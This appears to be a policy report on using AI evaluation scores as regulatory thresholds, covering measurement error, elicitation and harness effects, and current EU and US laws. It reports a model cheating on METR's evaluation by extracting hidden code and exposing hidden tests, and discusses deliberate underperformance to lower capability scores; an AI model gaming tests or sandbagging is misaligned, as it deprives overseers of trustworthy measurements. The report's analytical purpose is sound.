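# AI Evaluation Results as Criteria in Regulation and International Agreements, and How the Criteria Become Distorted

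## Evaluations, proxies and the four ways a rule can use a test result

An AI evaluation is a structured procedure that measures what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Developers first used evaluations mainly to compare models and report progress. Over the past few years, the results have also entered company policies, laws, purchasing rules and treaty proposals, where a score can determine whether a developer may release a model, must protect it more strictly, or wins a contract. In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary text meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories are asked to define measurable tiers of capability for serious risks, test their models, and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

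In a rule of this kind, the test result is a measurable proxy for the chance that the model will cause or enable serious harm, which nobody can measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends first on the kind of test that produced it.

### Kinds of evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability, from propensity evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use that ability harmfully. The first kind measures what the model can do when testers set it up to do its best, and the second measures what it tends to do when it is free to behave in several ways. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference as one between how a general-purpose model could behave in the real world and how it would. Testers use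 a handful of methods for both kinds of evaluation, and these methods vary a good deal in how much human judgement they need.

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a fixed set of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. A program compares the model's short answer with the correct one and counts the matches, so nobody has to judge the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test sets for comparing models) and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Only 17.1% used another language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human raters.

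An agent task gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a browser or the means to run code, and the tester assesses the result. A 2024 review of AI regulation by Convergence Analysis described an early pilot by METR, a non-profit that builds such tests. The researchers gave four agents twelve tasks to test whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. All four found a password in a file system. None tricked a university student into giving up login details, and one produced an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. A program can easily check whether an agent has found a password, but it is harder for one to judge whether a fake page would fool a student.

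Expert red-teaming has no answer key. Specialists use their own knowledge to decide how to attack the model, look for dangerous or unintended behaviour, and judge whether what they find matters. For example, Shevlane and colleagues report that OpenAI and its red-teamers tested GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds.

Human uplift studies measure how people perform when working with a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats them as randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI and compare the outcomes. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sketches one for biological weapons, in which participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of production but involve a pathogen that does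 not spread among humans. Such trials are slow and expensive. The word "uplift" also needs care in a legal text. The 2026 paper notes that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, rather than improvement in human performance.

Finally, safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model hold. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several test sets, including AgentHarm, which gives an agent 110 harmful multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime and records whether it complies. People wrote the scoring rubrics and a language model applies them, so the test can run unattended. A red team can also probe safeguards by hand, looking for jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules.

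An agency that must defend its decisions has good reason to prefer automated tests, because they are quick to repeat. But the Carnegie Endowment ranks the options for weapons-related testing by cost, and the practical tests are at the opposite end of its ranking from the most relevant ones.

### From harm to consequence

A rule that attaches a legal consequence to a test score depends on a chain of inferences from harm to capability, capability to test, test to score, score to threshold, and threshold to consequence. Researchers have worked out this chain most fully for biological weapons.

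The harm is a mass-casualty attack by someone who currently lacks the skill for it. The Carnegie Endowment translates this into a capability: the model can interactively advise a malicious actor until that actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. This assumes that the main obstacle for would-be attackers is a lack of expert advice. If the obstacle is instead materials or hands-on laboratory experience, the rule is based on the wrong capability. Shevlane and colleagues list unforeseen routes to harm and conditions outside the model among the basic limits of testing.

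The next inference is from the capability to a test. Ideally, researchers would recruit determined people without expertise, give them equipment, the internet and the model, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group did. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers fall back on harmless laboratory tasks, trials in which a human expert plays a future AI over chat (the transcripts then supply questions for an automated test), and, most often, plain questions about chemistry and biology. A model that cannot answer these plain questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, provided the test drew out its best performance. Good answers don't establish that it can, so somebody then has to run a harder test.

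Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A written driving exam measures knowledge of road signs reasonably well but parking ability poorly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on it does not predict how the model will handle large numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

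Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading score. The score may be too low if the testers did too little elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, further training and computing power to bring out the model's full ability. Contamination, where the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data, can make the score too high.

Somebody must then decide which score is too high, and the description of the danger seldom determines this. A METR template for company safety frameworks sets the unacceptable level for cyber offence at a model that can autonomously carry out attacks as sophisticated and large as typical state operations, for roughly the cost of hiring people to do it or less. No test measures capability in those units. The usual solution is to add a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. Samwald and colleagues likewise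 require a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full capability.

Finally, the consequence has to reduce the harm. A duty to train the model to refuse dangerous requests does little if outsiders obtain its weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the refusals. Paskov and colleagues raised this objection to Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove the safeguards with further training, so the result was a weak proxy for the risk. A mistake at any step can produce a false clearance, a result that wrongly places a dangerous model on the permitted side of a threshold. It can also impose unnecessary requirements on a harmless model.

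### Trigger, ceiling, pass mark and ranking

Rules can use a test result in four ways. One is as a trigger, a result that brings new duties into force. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, once a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company had to strengthen its security against theft and its barriers to misuse before it could continue.

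A ceiling is a result that a model may not exceed. OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy only models with a "post-mitigation" risk score of medium or below. This score was measured with safeguards in place, so better safeguards could bring a model under the ceiling without making it less capable. Campaigners have argued for ceilings on capability itself. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful models when tests show that they are close to copying themselves or building stronger successors. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends a treaty that would bind the most powerful states to a similar condition.

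A pass mark is a result that a model must reach before an authority permits it or a customer buys it. The Carnegie Endowment describes one version, in which a model's safeguards are approved only if a dedicated red team has tried and failed to defeat them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a broader scheme in which a system must reach several pass marks at once, so that high accuracy cannot make up for poor control.

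Ranking means using test results to divide contracts, money, computing power or access among competitors. For example, a ministry might give a contract to the bidder with the highest-scoring model. Ranking doesn't require a fixed threshold, and a developer's score matters only relative to its rivals' scores.

A single document can use test results in several ways. Under the EU Code, a capability tier acts as a trigger because reaching it brings further safeguards into force. If a signatory still finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, a requirement that is closer to a ceiling.

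A pass mark on a safety test rewards developers for higher scores, while a trigger or a ceiling on a capability test rewards them for lower ones. A developer can respond as the rule intends, by making the model safer or leaving out a dangerous ability, but there are easier ways to change the score. It can raise a safety score by training the model on the test's own questions or reporting only the favourable runs. It can lower a capability score by making less effort to draw out the model's abilities, using plain prompts, few tools and little computing power.

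A low score is easier to fake than a high one, because a model that can do a task can also fail it deliberately, while a model that cannot do the task will seldom succeed unless it has memorised the answer. A low capability score therefore means little until someone has checked the effort behind it. Developers' incentives change when the results are used to rank models. A developer may welcome a low score on a hacking test when a high score would bring security duties, but will want a high score on the same test when a defence ministry is using it to choose a supplier. Refusals also affect scores. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens does well on a test of safeguards and badly on a test of knowledge, although it may have the knowledge.

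The general problem is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, the number rises partly because staff end calls before solving the callers' problems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the idea to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once they were used for control, and its familiar wording to Strathern. Later work, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) surveys, distinguishes four variants. Shevlane and colleagues warned that if developers train AI models to pass a safety test, the test stops indicating risk. They compared doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in the emissions laboratory but not on the road.

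### Where the idea came from

The proposal to base rules on tests for extreme risks took shape in 2023. Shevlane and his co-authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, wanted test results to inform decisions about both training and releasing a model. They urged policymakers to require outside audits and to make the tests part of deployment regulation.

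That September, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out a version that companies could adopt on their own. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states the level of capability its current protections can handle and the conditions under which it would stop. METR saw these voluntary promises as a testbed for later regulation and did not expect them to be enough. It also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

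By 2024 the idea was generally called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and that sixteen companies had announced they would have something similar by the AI summit in France in 2025.

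Some people who take the risks seriously have criticised the approach. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments that someone might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared to behave deceptively, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all the conditions while development continued. The author chose the conditions with hindsight, which weakens the argument, but the post still shows how much depends on fixing the condition and its test in advance.

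Rules that depend on test results appeal to lawmakers partly for political reasons. METR pointed out that someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon and someone who thinks the worry is premature can agree to the same conditional rule, because each expects the tests to prove them right. Test results also track capability more directly than a model's size or cost does. A compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training, is easier to apply, but it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that many months after GPT-3's release, researchers found they could significantly improve its performance by prompting it to reason step by step. Its size and training cost had not changed, so only a test could have detected the improvement. In 2024, Convergence Analysis saw the main obstacle as a shortage of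 tests reliable enough to use in legislation. It said that this shortage kept governments from requiring developers to meet specific tests and left their rules on risk assessment vague.

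## From score to legal threshold: error, elicitation and scoring choices

Even a reliable test needs rules for how testers run it before its score can have legal effect. Suppose a law imposes new security duties on any model that completes at least 50 of the 100 tasks in a cyber test. The regulator must still choose the tasks, the effort testers put into elicitation, the model's tools and computing budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and the version of the model that counts. Any of these choices can determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

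### The tasks and the luck of one run

Take a model with a true success rate of 55%, meaning that it would solve 55% of a very large collection of similar tasks. The duties ought to apply to it, but on any particular 100 tasks it may solve more or fewer than 55. If the tasks are independent and the model has the same chance p of solving each one, the number it solves, X, follows the binomial distribution:

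P(X = k) = C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 100. With p = 0.55, the probabilities of solving 0 to 49 tasks add up to 0.135, so the model scores below the threshold in about 13% of single runs.

The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a test of n tasks. It is about 5 percentage points for the 100-task test, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks, the model would fall below the threshold about 2% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual bell-curve error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so the figures for the 100-task test should be calculated with the exact binomial formula or checked closely against it.

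The independence assumption often fails. Several tasks may require the same trick, so a model that knows the trick solves them all. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the score's variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of tasks in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples. The test is then about as informative as 33 independent tasks, and the chance of missing the model roughly doubles, to about 26%.

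Published error bars often don't reflect this problem. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for related answers can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A regulator that relied on such figures would treat many borderline results as clear.

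The law also has to specify what the score describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because it also reflects chance in which questions were chosen. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions while the evidence for a difference across the wider universe remains weak. A rule about dangerous ability concerns the wider universe, since attackers will not be limited to the regulator's 100 tasks.

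### Several runs, several attempts

Now suppose the law lets the developer run the test five times and report the lowest score. The 55% model's reported score then falls below the line unless all five runs reach it. If the runs are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.135)^5, or about 51%, even without any tampering by the developer. Pooling the five runs into a single score would cut that chance to about 1%. Reporting the highest score would almost always put the 55% model over the line, but it would also put a model with a true rate of 45% over the line about 64% of the time.

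These figures assume that each run uses fresh tasks, or that chance alone decides each result. If the developer reruns the same 100 tasks and the model always solves the same ones, every run gives the same score and the developer gains nothing by choosing the lowest. Real models fall between these cases. For the same reason, running 100 tasks ten times each doesn't give the precision of running 1,000 different tasks. The regulator can prevent selective reporting by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the developer to report all of them.

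A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Testers often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, a convention called pass@k. A model that solves each task 30% of the time would score about 51% with two independent attempts per task, which is enough to trigger the duties. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering "within four attempts", which can't be compared with a single-attempt score.

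*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured the effect of letting six models resubmit answers on five benchmarks. Averaged across the models, the gains over the first submission ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not.

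Allowing several attempts is realistic in a test of hacking ability, because an attacker can usually try again and can often see whether an attack worked. A hospital that wants a model to be right the first time needs the single-attempt score.

### Elicitation, tools and computing budget

The calculations so far assume that the test measures the model's full ability. If weak elicitation brings out only four fifths of that ability, the 55% model solves 44% of tasks, and a single run places it below the threshold about 87% of the time. With 400 tasks, this would rise to about 99%, because a larger test measures the 44% rate more precisely.

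Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching what a motivated bad actor would do with further training, prompting and computing power. It also notes that there is no clear stopping point, because someone can always find another way to improve a model's performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think testers may be able to meet this standard for misuse if they have more access than the public, such as being able to further train a version of the model without safety training. They see no such benchmark for harm that a model might cause on its own. Testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and it is unclear how they could show that they had.

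The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, advises testers to record every setting they try and to use separate tasks for improving prompts and for producing the final score (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result. Separating the tasks protects against prompts that work only on the tasks used to develop them, but it leaves few tasks for the score. If only 25 of the 100 tasks were left for scoring, even the fully elicited 55% model would fall below the threshold about 31% of the time. A regulator that wants good elicitation therefore also needs a large test, and the Network says that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

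The computing budget can affect a score as much as the prompts. Testers usually limit how many tokens (small units of text) a model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of cyber task that models can complete 80% of the time under different limits, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one model's result rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

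Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, a medical test, a far greater increase added only 0.3. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction for low budgets and has to find where the score levels off on each test.

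The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, also affects the result. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter. The best Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

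No law depends on ARC-AGI-3, but if one had set a threshold at 80%, the choice of harness would have decided Astra's legal status. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms and now reports both results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the other approach. Retaining reasoning and condensing histories, as the company's own products do, raised an earlier model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol).

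OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher figure, but its argument is sound for a trigger based on dangerous ability, which concerns what users could get the model to do. A common harness may be more suitable for ranking suppliers. A comparison that mixes scores from the two approaches is meaningless. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness.

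### What counts as success

Testers can agree on the tasks, tools and budget and still disagree about what counts as solving a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests.

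METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A law that imposed duties at 40 hours would have applied only under the last two conventions.

Each convention for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have managed honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although in a hacking test, finding a flaw in the testing system is evidence of hacking ability. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

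METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A rule tied strictly to the time horizon would not have allowed a judgement based on this other evidence.

### Which version of the model

Developers keep changing a model during and after testing, so one name may cover several systems. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 trials in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. The later figure appears to belong to the newer version. But luck could explain the improvement, because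 with only 10 trials each, two versions that both had a 45% chance of completing the attack would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The law also has to specify whether the score that counts comes from testing the model with or without safeguards, because refusals would lower the score on the cyber tasks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for both kinds of test. Tests without safeguards better show what someone who stole the model or successfully jailbroke it could do, while tests with safeguards are closer to what ordinary users will encounter.

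A score can also depend on which service runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may offer the same underlying model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. It tells testers to record the version, the provider and the settings. The regulator also has to decide how much a developer may change a model before an old score is no longer valid.

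### Where to put the line

Anterola and colleagues try to give a threshold a firmer basis by estimating the expected harm from cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does, then ask how much AI adds to the total. They start from annual damage of $500 billion without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other inputs are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support any number.

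A threshold's wording matters as well as its number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds that don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model, which is a useful check.

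The law must also say who has the burden of proof. In the 100-task example, a regulator that had to show with a standard 95% confidence interval that the true rate was above 50% would need a score of at least 61. A developer that had to show that the rate was below 50% would need a score of 39 or less. A score from 40 to 60 would prove neither. A model with a true rate of 55% would escape regulation about 87% of the time if the burden were on the regulator, and less than 0.1% of the time if it were on the developer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability, which is a reason to put the burden on the developer when the possible harm is severe. However, many developers of harmless models would then be unable to show that their models are harmless.

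A safety margin is a simpler way to allow for error. The regulator still considers 50% dangerous but applies the duties once the measured score reaches 40%. The table gives the chance that a single run triggers the duties. "Weak" elicitation again brings out four fifths of the model's ability.

| True success rate | Elicitation | Trigger at 50% | Trigger at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Full | 87% | Over 99% |
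| 55% | Weak | 13% | 82% |
| 48% | Full | 38% | 96% |
| 48% | Weak | 1% | 41% |

Moving the trigger cuts the chance of missing the weakly elicited 55% model from 87% to 18%. But the duties now often apply to a model whose true rate is 48%, which is below the level the law defines as dangerous. They apply 41% of the time if its developer tested it weakly and 96% if the developer tested it well. A fixed margin therefore penalises careful testing. A better rule would set a wide margin by default and narrow it for developers who can show that their elicitation was thorough.

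Margins also have to allow for improvements after the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that lets the company test more often or move its alert threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. A company can change its own policy quickly, but a legislature that wants the same flexibility would have to let a regulator adjust the threshold without new legislation.

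### One line or several

With a single cut-off, the result on one task can decide whether a developer has no duties or all of them. Graduated duties reduce the consequences of such errors. In the example, a score of 40% could require the developer to notify the regulator and pay for a second test on fresh tasks with a larger computing budget, while the full security duties would still start at 50%. A fully elicited model with a true rate of 55% would score below 40% less than once in a thousand runs, so its developer would almost never avoid all duties. The 48% model would often face a second test, but that is a much smaller burden than permanent security duties.

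Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber-risk thresholds, from assistance with multi-step operations, through finding vulnerabilities without human help, to complete attacks on well-defended targets. The lowest would apply once a model's rate of completing the attack in The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of trials chosen in advance. They prefer this to a figure such as 5% because it is easier to defend, given that no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

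The requirement that the lower end of an exact confidence interval be above zero is meant to keep the result from depending on a single lucky run, but one success in any number of trials is enough to meet it. A model that truly succeeds 10% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of failing all ten of ten trials and going undetected. Requiring two or three successes would guard against a fluke, but the regulator would then need many more trials to detect the same model.

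Graduated duties have drawbacks. Each extra line needs its own justification and gives developers and regulators something else to dispute. An early line helps only if models cross it some time before they become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, who discuss "yellow lines" that call for extreme caution and "red lines" at which development must stop, point out that nobody can yet predict how large that gap will be. A new model could therefore cross both lines at once.

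## What current laws and bills do with test results

The cyber test in the previous section had a legal threshold of 50 tasks. The main AI safety laws in force in the European Union and the United States set no such threshold for test results. They require developers to run tests and disclose the results, but mostly let developers decide which results are bad enough to act on. Several bills before the US Congress would let the government stop a release, but the leading ones rely on an official's or a judge's assessment of the danger rather than a score.

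Some laws and bills require developers to test their models and publish the results. A developer breaks the law by failing to test or by hiding the result, but a bad result carries no penalty of its own. A result can also trigger heavier duties or serve as a pass mark for release. In some texts, an official or a judge deciding whether to stop a release weighs the result alongside other facts, and no particular score determines the decision.

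### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving benchmark scores a direct legal effect. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the tools for judging these capabilities, so a score can help trigger the extra duties, but the Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score.

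Even without test results, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Poor benchmark results would support this argument, so the developer has a reason to put little effort into drawing out the model's full capabilities during testing.

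The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, number of users, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. For the evaluations, the Commission looks at how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Annex doesn't weight these factors, so a high score can contribute to a classification without deciding it. The Commission may amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through secondary legislation, so it could later introduce a numerical trigger without a new Act.

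Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article sets no passing score, but the developer must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Code of Practice makes the duty more specific. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. But each signatory sets its own capability tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach opposite decisions while both follow the Code.

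Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

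The Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European law already allows the Commission to use test evidence to take a model off the market, but the Commission must find the evidence persuasive, and no score obliges it to act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state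 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. It is also meant to generate evidence for later policy. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

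SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so it can make a developer's own score threshold binding even though the law sets none. Suppose a company's framework promises stronger security for any model that completes 50 of the 100 cyber tasks. If its model completes 55 and the company changes nothing, the attorney general has a clear case. If the framework promises action only when a model gives attackers "substantial" help, the same result is much harder to use in court. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to prefer vague thresholds.

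New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar design. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas the deadlines in California and the EU Code depend on severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

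Illinois has enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it, like the California and New York laws, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers mandatory disclosure the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is also the best argument against writing a score into a statute, since a legislature that chose a benchmark two years ago might now be enforcing a test that every leading model passes.

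California adopted two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

The EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore require testing and disclosure but don't set a score to meet, and AEI's description of SB 315 fits this pattern. Even so, a European developer can face heavier duties partly because its model did well on benchmarks, and a Californian developer can be fined for ignoring a threshold that it wrote itself. Only the EU Act explicitly lets a regulator seek a model's withdrawal.

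### Federal reviews without a published standard

The US federal government has no comparable statute, but Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that more than two dozen advocates had sent the White House a letter asking it to explain how the reviews work. According to IAPP, the White House had shared an outline with a handful of technology companies but had not made the details public.

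*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, an August 2026 press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators similarly objected to unpredictable treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and to unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security. Without a public standard, a developer can't tell which test results would cause problems, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats similar results alike.

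The reviews may also be less voluntary than they look. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That gives its competitors a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the executive order requires.

In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

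### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed federal proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties would increase with company size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

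If a very large developer's new model does well on a demanding cyber test, the developer first compares the result with the threshold in its own published framework and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Those requirements could eventually include more specific thresholds, but the bill itself contains none.

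If the developer goes ahead, it must publish its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model. It may redact them to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the Under Secretary receives the full version. A separate auditor checks every year whether the developer has followed its framework.

A very large developer must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill requires the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This resembles a pass mark, but no test measures benefits and catastrophic risk on the same scale. Two competent verifiers could accept the same cyber score for a model but disagree about the value of the medical research it might speed up.

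The verifier reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not responding to its report. It doesn't list rejecting the verifier's advice as a separate violation, although the Under Secretary must specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

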